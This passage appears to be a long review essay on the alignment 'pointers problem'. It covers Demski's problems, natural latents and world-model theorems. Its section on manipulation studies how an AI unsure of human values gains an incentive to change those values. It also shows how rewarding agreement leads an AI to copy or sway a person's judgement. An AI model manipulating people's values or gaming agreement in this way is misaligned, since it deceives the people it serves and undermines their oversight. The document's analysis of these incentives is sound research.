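Abram Demski, who had worked on similar questions before Wentworth, wrote a follow-up in 2021 called *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. It divides the subject into five problems, all of which matter because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once something optimises it. Demski takes the law to imply that an approximate version of someone's values is almost never good enough for a powerful optimiser.

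The genocide case illustrates what Demski calls the amplified values problem. People lack the brainpower to evaluate whole worlds, so somebody has to define what evaluating them properly would mean. One proposal, debate, defines the right answer as whatever wins an idealised argument between AIs with a human judge. Another, coherent extrapolated volition, defines it as what people would think if they were smarter, knew more and had grown up together for longer. Demski wants any such proposal to include a practical method as well as a definition. Wentworth commented that "evaluate more precisely" slightly misdescribes the task, because people probably never evaluate their values and only compare actions whose effects differ in a few simple ways. In his view, they need help comparing actions whose effects differ in many complicated ways.

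The compressed pointer problem arises because nobody can write out human values in full. Engineers would have to give the AI something much shorter that leads it to those values, such as the aim of cooperating with people whose goals it has yet to discover. Another problem is identifiability, since the evidence may not single out one set of values. Stuart Armstrong has shown this formally for preferences inferred from behaviour, and favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

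Even if the AI has somehow extracted the person's values exactly, an ontology mismatch remains when those values are about variables that its model lacks. Demski considers this problem Wentworth's main subject.

His last problem is manipulation. An AI that has to satisfy human values, and is still unsure what they are, has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. Designers could build it to help only the person as she is at the current moment, so that it gains nothing by changing her later. Its goal would then keep shifting, but only as much as hers does. Designers could instead have it help the person as she was when they switched it on. That goal is more stable, but if she later changed, the AI might resist her on behalf of her earlier self.

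A third idea is to remove the manipulative causal paths from the AI's model before it plans. Demski objects that this can make the model absurd. Suppose Sally, the AI's creator, and Ben are in the same room, hear the same words and are equally persuadable, but the AI must treat Sally as immune to persuasion. The AI may then make plans that depend on the two reacting differently, which they never will. Demski regards manipulation as mostly separate from ontology mismatch, although a poor solution to the mismatch could strengthen the incentive to manipulate.

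### Curing depression without a concept of it

People usually talk about depression as a single hidden condition with many symptoms. Demski notes that many psychologists think it is instead a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. There is still a good practical reason to think in terms of a hidden condition, which is that it makes the model smaller. For five yes-or-no symptoms, a model that allows for every pattern of dependence needs 31 probabilities, while a model with one hidden yes-or-no cause needs 11. If the smaller model predicts about as well, a brain with limited capacity should use it. But people who think this way believe the condition exists in addition to its symptoms, rather than seeing it as a useful simplification, and they want to get rid of it.

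Suppose people could never hold the detailed network in their minds, and an AI has the network but no variable for depression. Its better understanding ought to make it better at helping. But it could go wrong by convincing people that depression has been cured, or by adopting their cruder model and losing its advantage. Wentworth treats the two models as languages and looks for the most faithful translation. Demski thinks this is close to right, but points out that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. De Blanc's method has this defect, since it always returns some map. Demski also sees no strong reason why the people being helped would want a translation as such.

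Demski asks what people would want from an AI whose model they can't follow. They can still form beliefs about how well the model works. For example, in their own model there is a fact about how depressed a given person is, and they can ask whether the AI's estimate reliably correlates with that fact. Demski's criterion is that the AI should pursue people's values using models that those people believe track the truth about the things they care about.

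The AI's target has to correlate with the truth as people conceive of it, not with their estimates. Suppose a woman thinks that she correctly judges whether a friend is depressed 70% of the time, and that the AI does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. If engineers reward the AI for agreeing with her, honest answers will agree 66% of the time, and copying her will agree every time. The AI could also increase agreement by changing her mind. If the AI instead has to be right by her standards, she has a reason to prefer its estimate to her own, because she thinks it is more accurate.

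To show that such trust is possible, Demski describes a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better drugs and therapies. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of a patient over their own, even without understanding the theory.

They would also trust a fraud whose forged certificates were good enough. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective. Since hidden variables may not objectively exist, he thinks it is up to people to decide what would count as a more accurate model of them. This is persuasive for depression, where much of the dispute is about how to group symptoms that everyone can see. It is less persuasive for an infection. A patient who believes that a quack tracks her infection better than the laboratory does is wrong, and an AI that deferred to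 her standards would be acting on her mistake.

### When the ghosts are gone

If what a person values does not exist, there is nothing for an estimate of it to track. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy. An obvious reply is that the AI has nothing to do, because if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy.

Demski changes the example to show why this isn't enough. In the new version, you and almost everyone you know try to make the ghosts of your ancestors happy, and then you learn that there are no ghosts. Pleasing them had been your justification for honesty and diligence, and your reason for thinking it wrong to murder members of your family.

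Demski points out that even this need not be a problem for alignment. A person's beliefs may already include how she would respond to the news, and an AI that had learned her values well enough would have learned this too. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay gives a mathematical version of a similar idea. A person learns, so her "world model" is better seen as a prior over many models. The reviewer starts from a coarse model that defines the rewards and leaves much of the world's behaviour unspecified. Each hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed model with a map $\iota$ from its states to the coarse ones, and a state $s$ gets the reward $r(\iota(s))$. This resembles de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, except that every hypothesis comes with its map, so the agent never has to search for one after its old model fails. The agent can therefore learn a great deal of physics without losing its goal. However,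 the coarse model never changes, so it must already define the reward for a world without ghosts.

Demski's final version of the example attacks that assumption. Without ghosts, you wouldn't know what to do with yourself. You would settle on something eventually, and a good enough psychologist could predict what, but from where you stand now you don't trust that reaction to be a good one. You would want to think about it carefully, and to be wiser than you are when you did. He describes three ways it might go:

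- You drop the explanations and keep the values, so you still think that lying is bad.
- You drop everything that you justified by ghosts, and are left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing (of the non-ceremonial kind).
- You keep some of it, perhaps by working out which values you would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

Demski sees the need for philosophical help with this choice as the essence of ontology mismatch. De Blanc had already noted that people face ontological crises, and suggested finding out how they reinterpret their values. That would help, but we still wouldn't know which of their reactions they would endorse.

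The choice depends partly on information that a utility function leaves out. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated and values being free of flu. A utility function can record both facts, but not that she values the vaccination *because* she values being free of flu. An AI that knew this reason would know to stop arranging vaccinations for her if the vaccine turned out not to work. Similarly, whether an AI should keep aiming at honesty once the ghosts are gone depends on whether people valued honesty because of the ghosts or only explained it that way.

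A person's behaviour won't reliably settle what the AI should aim at. A commenter on Demski's essay considers people who burn incense for the ghosts. They may do it for the ghosts' sake, to conform to their culture or because they like incense, and an AI that knows there are no ghosts should take the other two explanations seriously. Shard theorists, who think of values as many separate influences on decisions, reply that most of a person's motives never depended on ghosts.

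### Doing what people expect to go well

If people can judge an AI without sharing its concepts, perhaps it need not translate their values into its own model. Demski had proposed something of this kind in *Policy Alignment* (2018). Under his proposal, the AI tries to choose the action $i$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_H[u_H \mid \text{the AI takes action } i \text{ when it knows } e]$$

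where $H$ indicates that both the probabilities and the utilities are the person's. The AI uses its own beliefs only to estimate this quantity.

One attraction is that the AI doesn't have to separate what the person believes from what she wants. Demski imagines an agent that maximises love and seems to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. It may consider a loveless universe extremely improbable, or it may not care what happens in one. The agent's choices are the same in either case, like those of the two robots on the ward, and under this proposal the AI doesn't need to know which description is right.

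Demski's proposal leads to different actions from ordinary value learning when the AI and the people disagree. Suppose the AI is confident that a plan would be very good for them, they are confident that it would be very bad, and there is no time to test it. Under ordinary value learning, the AI combines their utilities with its own beliefs and carries out the plan, but under Demski's proposal it does not.

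A critic in the comments replied that if an AI knows the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket, whether or not its owner knows that it knows. Demski answered that this depends on what the owner thinks of the AI. If the owner believes it is well calibrated about lottery tickets, she will approve of its buying them when it is confident, and it will buy, but she has no reason to want that if she believes it is often deluded about them. Human ignorance therefore limits the AI less than it might seem to, because people can approve of its relying on methods they trust more than themselves.

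This formula is nearly the one that the AI had to maximise when it asked a person to rank its actions. The main difference is that the condition now includes what the AI knows, so her trust in its knowledge can make up for her lack of time and poor predictions. Her trust helps much less with the requirement that the action exist in her model. Demski acknowledges that the AI may be responding to a stream of data that no person could understand, and that people might not understand even a short program that summarised its policy. The proposal keeps the person's model, despite its limits, so that the utility is never undefined. If the AI is much better informed than the people it helps, the outcome then depends almost entirely on whether their trust in it is justified.

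### If people have no utility function

The person in Wentworth's account has consistent preferences over everything, but real people don't. This objection applies to much more than the pointers problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a survey of alignment papers, found that 79% of them neither defined nor described what they meant by values, though 90% treated values as measurable and 53% treated them as static.

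*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions at best approximate what people prefer. Its example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option to the other without regarding them as equally good. The paper cites experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

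Wentworth agrees that human values probably form only a partial order, one that ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked, but he argues that this doesn't solve the pointers problem. One can represent a partial order as a set of utility functions, as if the person were a committee that prefers one option to another when its members agree. Each member's utility is still a function of latent variables in the person's model, so the pointers problem arises for each member.

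That seems right, and incompleteness can even make the problem worse. Suppose the patient has two utility functions, one for strength and one for clarity of mind. A drug would make her stronger and foggier, so she has no preference about taking it. The robot's model has a variable for clarity but none for strength. If its engineers fill the gap by giving every outcome the same strength score, and count one option as better when neither function scores it lower and at least one scores it higher, the robot will firmly refuse her the drug, even though she finds the choice hard. If the engineers instead require both functions to score the better option higher, the robot will never prefer one option to another. Neither result gives any sign that a variable is missing.

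People who have to choose anyway will look inconsistent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person with two utilities who settles each forced choice by a weighted average, with a weight that varies somewhat between occasions. If the drug is better than no drug by 2 on strength and worse by 1 on clarity, she will take it whenever the weight on strength is above one third. If that weight averages 0.4 and typically varies by about 0.11, she takes the drug about 73% of the time. An AI that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this variation as mistakes. The paper proves that, in its model, such an AI will never defer to her if it has no uncertainty about her utility. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" restores deference, but the AI can then act only when one option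 is better on every count, and it remains undecided about the rest.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) observes that preference data cannot reveal a person's values where the choice is hard, because she has no preference for the data to record. This also limits the use of preference data in solving the pointers problem, since the cases in which her old concepts don't fit a new model are likely to be hard choices.

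Context-dependence is a bigger problem for Wentworth's picture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people often construct their preferences when they need them. In their account, a person first evaluates the options under several concepts, such as health or honesty, then weighs these evaluations according to the context, and then decides. The first stage has a pointers problem like the original. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one must estimate the latent goals of the person it was meant to help. But if the weighing happens anew each time, there may be no fixed function to carry over into the AI's model, even if the AI could find every variable. The values might also change over time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the problem of finding out what people want and what actions will lead to from the problems of deciding what the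 target should be and following it as it changes. A perfect translation between the person's model and the AI's would help mainly with the first problem.

A more radical objection is that there may be no unique fact about what a person values. The commenter with the incense example thinks of human values as part of whatever model someone uses to describe a human being, and there are many such models. On this view, it makes little sense to worry that an AI only approximates the patient's true values, because there is nothing definite to approximate. Wentworth has answered a similar objection with the case of a robot whose programmer gave it a utility function. An observer can describe the robot as atoms, circuits or code, and find different "goals" at each level, but there is no doubt about what "the utility function I programmed" refers to. Having many possible descriptions therefore doesn't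 by itself make a goal indefinite. But the patient may not be like the robot, whose goal anyone can look up in its code. When her doctors ask what she means by getting her strength back, she may have to work out part of the answer as she replies.

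## When can a concept be translated from one model to another?

The philosopher W. V. Quine popularised the point that two theories can make all the same predictions and still describe the world in quite different terms. If that usually happened, the patient could not expect anything in the robot's model to match her strength. But babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the words might refer to. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes this as one sign that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, this happens because the environment has a structure of its own, and minds that must predict it efficiently will converge on many of the same concepts.

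That hypothesis is empirical. The 2025 paper proves a narrower result, giving the conditions under which an agent can be sure that its latent variable has a counterpart in another agent's model, without having seen that model.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latent variables to explain them.

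A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Suppose a die has an unknown bias. The early rolls help to predict the later ones, but only because they give information about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing more about the later rolls from the early ones, so the bias mediates between them.

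A latent variable is redundant if any one observable is enough to determine it. For example, any small patch of a bicycle's frame in a photograph reveals the bicycle's colour. Wentworth and Lorell measure departures from perfect redundancy by conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the latent variable that remains once one observable is known. This is 0 if the observable determines the latent variable, and 1 bit if the latent variable remains as uncertain as a fair coin flip.

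A natural latent meets both conditions. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring one region gives the temperature of the whole gas, and once you know the temperature, the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant region.

A natural latent contains everything that two observables share and nothing else. Suppose two raffle tickets each have the date of the draw and their own random number printed on them. The date is a natural latent. The month is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the tickets also share the day. The date combined with the first ticket's number does mediate, but it can't be read off the second ticket, so it isn't redundant.

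### Why the conditions guarantee a translation

The central theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant latent. Intuitively, if both observables carry some piece of information, and everything they share passes through the mediator, the mediator must carry it too. In the exact case, a redundant latent $\Lambda'$ is a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the mediator, $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given the mediator. Only a constant is independent of itself, so the mediator determines $\Lambda'$.

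Now suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Bob's latent must mediate, because the setup requires each agent's latents to explain all the dependence between the observables. Since Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, Bob's determines Alice's. Alice can rely on this whatever the rest of Bob's model looks like, so the result is relevant to an AI that nobody has built yet.

The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent variable, because once he knows $X_1$, he can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. He could equally use $X_2$. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, it has to be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. A concept that fails the test may still have a counterpart in some particular model, but Alice can't count on that in advance.

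The same reasoning applies when a single agent replaces its model. De Blanc's temperature robot is close to the ideal case. If the classical model correctly predicted how thermometers in two parts of the region would agree, any quantum model that explains their agreement must determine the temperature, whether or not it refers to atoms. The theorem identifies cases where a good map between two models must exist.

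### Two thousand coin flips

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the size of the errors matters. In the paper's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are the observables, and the bias mediates between them exactly. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same median. They are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the doubtful cases make up about 0.06 of the range of possible biases, and in those cases the median is uncertain by up to 1 bit. That suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

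With two observables, the approximate version of the theorem adds the errors as follows:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Someone who knows the bias is therefore uncertain about the median by at most 0.12 bits on average, which is like being 98% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. This bound is loose, since the true value is about 0.04 bits. Carol takes the median from the first batch, so only the second has any redundancy error, and counting that error once lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

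How one divides the data also matters. A single roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, so the bias is not redundant over single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend splitting 1,000 rolls into two groups of 500, each of which gives a good estimate of the bias.

### What the agents must already agree on

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations in the same way. Demski points out in *Condensation* (2025) that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. A commenter on an earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, similarly suspects that the theory is circular, because it seems to start with "dogs are things" and work backwards, whereas physicists started with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy. The objection is weaker for crude divisions, since people and an AI can probably agree to treat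 Monday's observations and Tuesday's as separate.

Demski was reviewing a rival theory by Sam Eisenstat, in which latent variables are like notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Putting shared information in shared notebooks reduces this total. For example, one notebook on differential equations can serve questions about both fluids and populations. Eisenstat proved that any two sets of latent variables that come close enough to the minimum must roughly correspond.

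Eisenstat's theory covers whole systems of overlapping concepts, but some data cannot be organised this way, and the theory does not account for how much computation is needed. Demski explains in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) that both theories assume the agents share a few given variables and derive the other shared concepts from those. In Eisenstat's theory, the agents need not observe the given variables directly, as long as they agree that the variables exist.

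Agreement on predictions is harder to get. Alice and Bob only need to agree about the two observables in question, and small differences do little harm. But people often want an AI because it predicts better than they do. Suppose the patient thinks that fever and a fast pulse go together only because infection causes both, but the robot has learned that dehydration also causes both. Under the robot's probabilities, infection doesn't explain all the dependence between fever and pulse, so it is not a natural latent.

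Part of the guarantee can still hold in this case. If she can read the concept off each observable alone, and the robot's probabilities also imply that the two readings nearly always match, then the concept is still redundant. Any variable in the robot's model that explains the dependence between the observables will therefore determine the concept. This condition is hard to meet. For example, two tests that err independently, each 10% of the time, disagree on 18% of patients.

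### Which valued concepts qualify?

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, which matter more for alignment. The essay proposes test cases ranging from an enclosed gas, through balls, oranges and dogs, to monogamy and consciousness. They include individuals, such as a ball called Bluey and a dog called Fido, as well as categories.

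Fido looks like a good candidate. Wentworth and Lorell expect to find natural latents where part of a system's state persists and the rest is scrambled. Fido's markings and temperament are the same at two meetings a month apart, but his position in the garden is not. The patient's strength also changes little between Monday and Tuesday. But her height and blood group persist too, so the natural latent is the whole bundle of her lasting characteristics, and strength is one redundant part of it. If each day's observations reveal her strength, anything in the robot's model that explains all the connections between the two days must determine her strength.

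One commenter doubts that "chair" would pass. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats vary a great deal physically, but one person can sit on any of them. The concept may still pass, because how people use an object is observable too. Seeing either an object's shape or people sitting on it helps an observer predict the other, though only roughly, since people also sit on rocks. But the concept then depends on there being people around. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), a sequel to the test-suite essay, stresses that natural latents belong to a particular environment, and that language models have mostly observed text rather than the physical world.

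Honesty is a harder case. Another commenter observes that people don't call an ant trap dishonest, even though it deceives ants, probably because they don't regard ants as parties to a conversation. The commenter worries that a superintelligent AI might see people the same way. A reply adds that calling something dishonest usually implies that it is bad. Two people could therefore agree on every observable fact about a wartime ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest. An AI might predict which word each of them would use, but the theorem would not determine which of them it should follow. People do not even agree on which observations would reveal consciousness, so it is unclear how anyone would test that concept for redundancy.

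### Do separately trained networks converge?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different data, such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and gave the captions to language models and the pictures to vision models. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

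*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples. The translations were good enough to extract information about diseases from the representations of patient records. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that a rotation can translate between representations learned from different people's brain scans, also without matched examples.

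Convergence between language and vision models is weaker than it first appeared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wider networks raise some scores even for unrelated data, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They corrected for this by shuffling the text-image pairs many times and measuring how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall similarity. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours.

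Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 items are too few to reveal disagreements about detail. With so few pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that one language model and one vision model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still shared between 35% and 62% in the enlarged collections. Agreement between text and images held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. So language and vision models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

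The latest reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), separates which items are related from how far apart they are. Besides comparing neighbours, the researchers linked all the items in each model into the tree with the shortest total length and checked which links two models shared. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance on both tests. When the researchers also required distances to match fairly closely, less than 6% of the agreement remained. Stricter scoring was bound to lower the totals, but it also weakened the tendency of more capable models to agree more. The study used the original 1,024 pairs, so it does not answer the objection about detail.

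*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. For text and images, the evidence supports only coarse agreement. This is encouraging for translating a concept like "dog", but much less so for values, where Demski's warning about approximate targets applies. There is also little evidence about models that predict the effects of actions, which agents use to plan. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored.

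These similarity scores do not test for natural latents either, because they do not measure mediation or redundancy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects on philosophical grounds that similar patterns of activity do not establish what a representation is about.

### Finding the concept and using it

Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that some function maps Bob's latent variables to Alice's. It doesn't supply the function, which may need all of Bob's variables as inputs and be extremely complicated. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still do the "hard work" of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* compares a neural network to a compressed file, whose contents may be well organised but are hard to read without unpacking it. The success of translation without matched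 examples suggests that finding a translation may sometimes be easier than this implies, at least between models of the same kind of data.

A system may also contain a piece of information without using it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the part of the activity that the classifier relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed. Because the shared signal was faint, the experiment is weak evidence about concepts that models represent strongly. But it illustrates why researchers have to change a representation, and not just read it, to learn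 whether it affects what a model does.

Alice and Bob only make predictions, and the theorem does not mention actions or preferences. Even an exact match for the patient's strength would therefore not make the robot act on it.

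## Does a trained agent contain a world model that nobody built in?

In the theorem about natural latents, Alice and Bob both start with a probabilistic model. A network trained only to act might not have one, and then nothing in it could correspond to the patient's strength. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep reacting to what it perceives. The success of model-free agents at many tasks has seemed to support his view.

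Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its actions change the world, whatever its architecture or training method.

### Questions that reveal a probability

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state exactly and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a good approximation of all these probabilities, because the probabilities are enough to simulate any course of action.

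The agent receives a goal as an input, along with the history so far, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal can combine several of these in sequence or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate $\delta$ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth $n$.

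Suppose the hospital robot can see directly whether a patient is infected, and cured patients can catch the infection again. The antibiotic still cures 80% of infections. To find out whether the robot has learned this, an analyst gives it an either-or goal: press a green button and then get at most $k$ cures in ten treatments, or press a red button and then get more than $k$. The first press commits the robot to one alternative, so it reveals which one the robot is more likely to achieve. When $k$ is 7, the chance of at most $k$ cures is 32%, so the best choice is red. When $k$ is 8, the chance is 62%, so the best choice is green. The switch at eight gives an estimate of 0.8. A robot with a $\delta$ of 0.5 might not switch until nine, because at eight the worse alternative is still more than half as likely as the better one. The analyst's estimate would then be 0.9.

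By repeating this for every transition, the analyst recovers the whole model. If $p$ stands for the true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, the estimate is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and a $\delta$ of 0, the error is at most 0.1. (A depth of 51 allows 25 attempts, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening press takes one.) If $\delta$ rises to 0.9, the bound rises to 0.32, but goals of depth 501 would bring it back to 0.1. So even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have learned a lot if it maintains that level over very long goals.

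The bound is much looser, relative to the probability, for rare events. For a probability of 0.01, again with a depth of 51 and a $\delta$ of 0, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability itself. A robot could therefore satisfy the bound without ever having learned that a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a hundred.

A second theorem shows why the goals have to extend beyond the next step. Suppose an agent only has to bring about some condition immediately, and always picks the best action for doing so. It has to know which action is best for each target, but not how well that action works. A robot that gives every infected patient an antibiotic makes the right choice whether the drug cures 80% of them or 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy puts no limit on any transition probability. Its choices would also be optimal in an environment where all the actions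 had the same effect, whatever that effect was.

### The experiment

To test the procedure, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on random sequences of eleven different lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten new agents for each length. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well. With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training data to 0.034 for those with the most.

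*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low average failure rate and allows the agent to choose partly at random. That makes the result more relevant to real systems, which usually do well on average and badly on some tasks.

However, the agents in the experiment were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its data and planned with them, although the recovery procedure had access only to the agents' choices. The experiment therefore shows that an analyst can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one, but not that a model arises in a system nobody built to have one. The paper relies on the theorem for that second conclusion.

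### A table that passes the test

The theorem proves that the policy determines the transition probabilities, but it doesn't show that the agent represents them. The proof uses only a small family of either-or goals, which an agent could handle with a lookup table. In the 20-state environment, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts per goal, the table would need about 50,000 entries for the opening choices and another 400 for getting from one state to another. An analyst could work out the probabilities from these entries, even though none of them is a probability or a prediction.

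Richens and colleagues infer that the internal activity of a capable network must encode a world model, because that activity determines its policy. This is correct in the same sense that the table encodes one. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Similarly, Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that a related 2024 theorem about agents that adapt to changed environments leaves open whether the causal model is represented inside the agent.

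Levine also asks whose latent variables a recovered model uses. In the theorem they are the analyst's, since the analyst chooses the list of states and writes the goals in terms of it. A robot that tracks several hundred species of bacteria could press the same buttons as a robot with a single variable for infection. The procedure would recover the same model from both, but a utility function over "infected" would be defined only in the second robot's variables. The procedure therefore can't detect the difference that an ontological crisis depends on.

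The transition probabilities also don't determine how the variables in a state affect one another at a given moment. Almost any set of them is compatible with either fever causing a fast pulse or a fast pulse causing fever. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to pursue new goals in the same environment.

The theorem also requires an agent that accepts any goal an analyst gives it. Because these goals come from outside the agent, the theorem doesn't show whether the agent has values of its own, or where they would be. It doesn't apply to the robot with the two-line policy, which accepts no goals.

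### Two older theorems

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues explain that the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpreted the policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But it could assign the same action to every state, so by this standard a robot that always waits might count as a model of the ward.

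Savage's theorem has a different limitation, which is that it derives beliefs and a utility function from the consistency of an agent's preferences, and those beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, which hasn't had to learn anything. Their own theorem assumes that the agent achieves long goals in the real environment nearly as often as possible, which a consistent agent that is wrong about everything can't do. It also requires knowing only which action the agent takes, whereas Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all the acts the agent might have taken.

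The paper describes a variant of its theorem that is closer to Savage's. If the agent's choices are assumed to be nearly the best ones according to its own model, the same questions recover that model, whether it is true or false. This would be useful for finding out what a system believes, but it can't show that the system has a model, because it assumes one.

### When the agent cannot see the state

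The original hospital robot has only a thermometer, and Richens and colleagues did not settle what such an agent would have to learn about latent variables. This open question matters more for the two problems than anything else in the theorem, because most things people value are latent.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to this case, and to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin does at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Only the first press requires knowledge. After that, the agent can act at random, since it will eventually reach the relevant state and take the relevant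 action by accident, possibly without ever finding out that it has achieved the goal.

Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and says it arises because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the probabilities. For example, if every state produced the same observation, the probabilities would not affect the agent's success.

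That condition is demanding, because a robot can be good at goals about hidden infections only if it already takes the word "infection" in a goal to refer to infection. Getting it to do so is the task of ontology identification. We can use the extension to infer what a robot must have learned only after somebody has solved that problem, so the extension can't be part of the solution.

Nayebi starts from observations instead. In this version the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce a given result, such as a high reading tomorrow if the robot withholds the antibiotic. Suppose two patients have normal readings today but different histories, and the chance of a high reading tomorrow is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish these histories, it must bet the same way on both. On average, its success rate is then at least 44% below the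 best possible rate. So a robot that bets well must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

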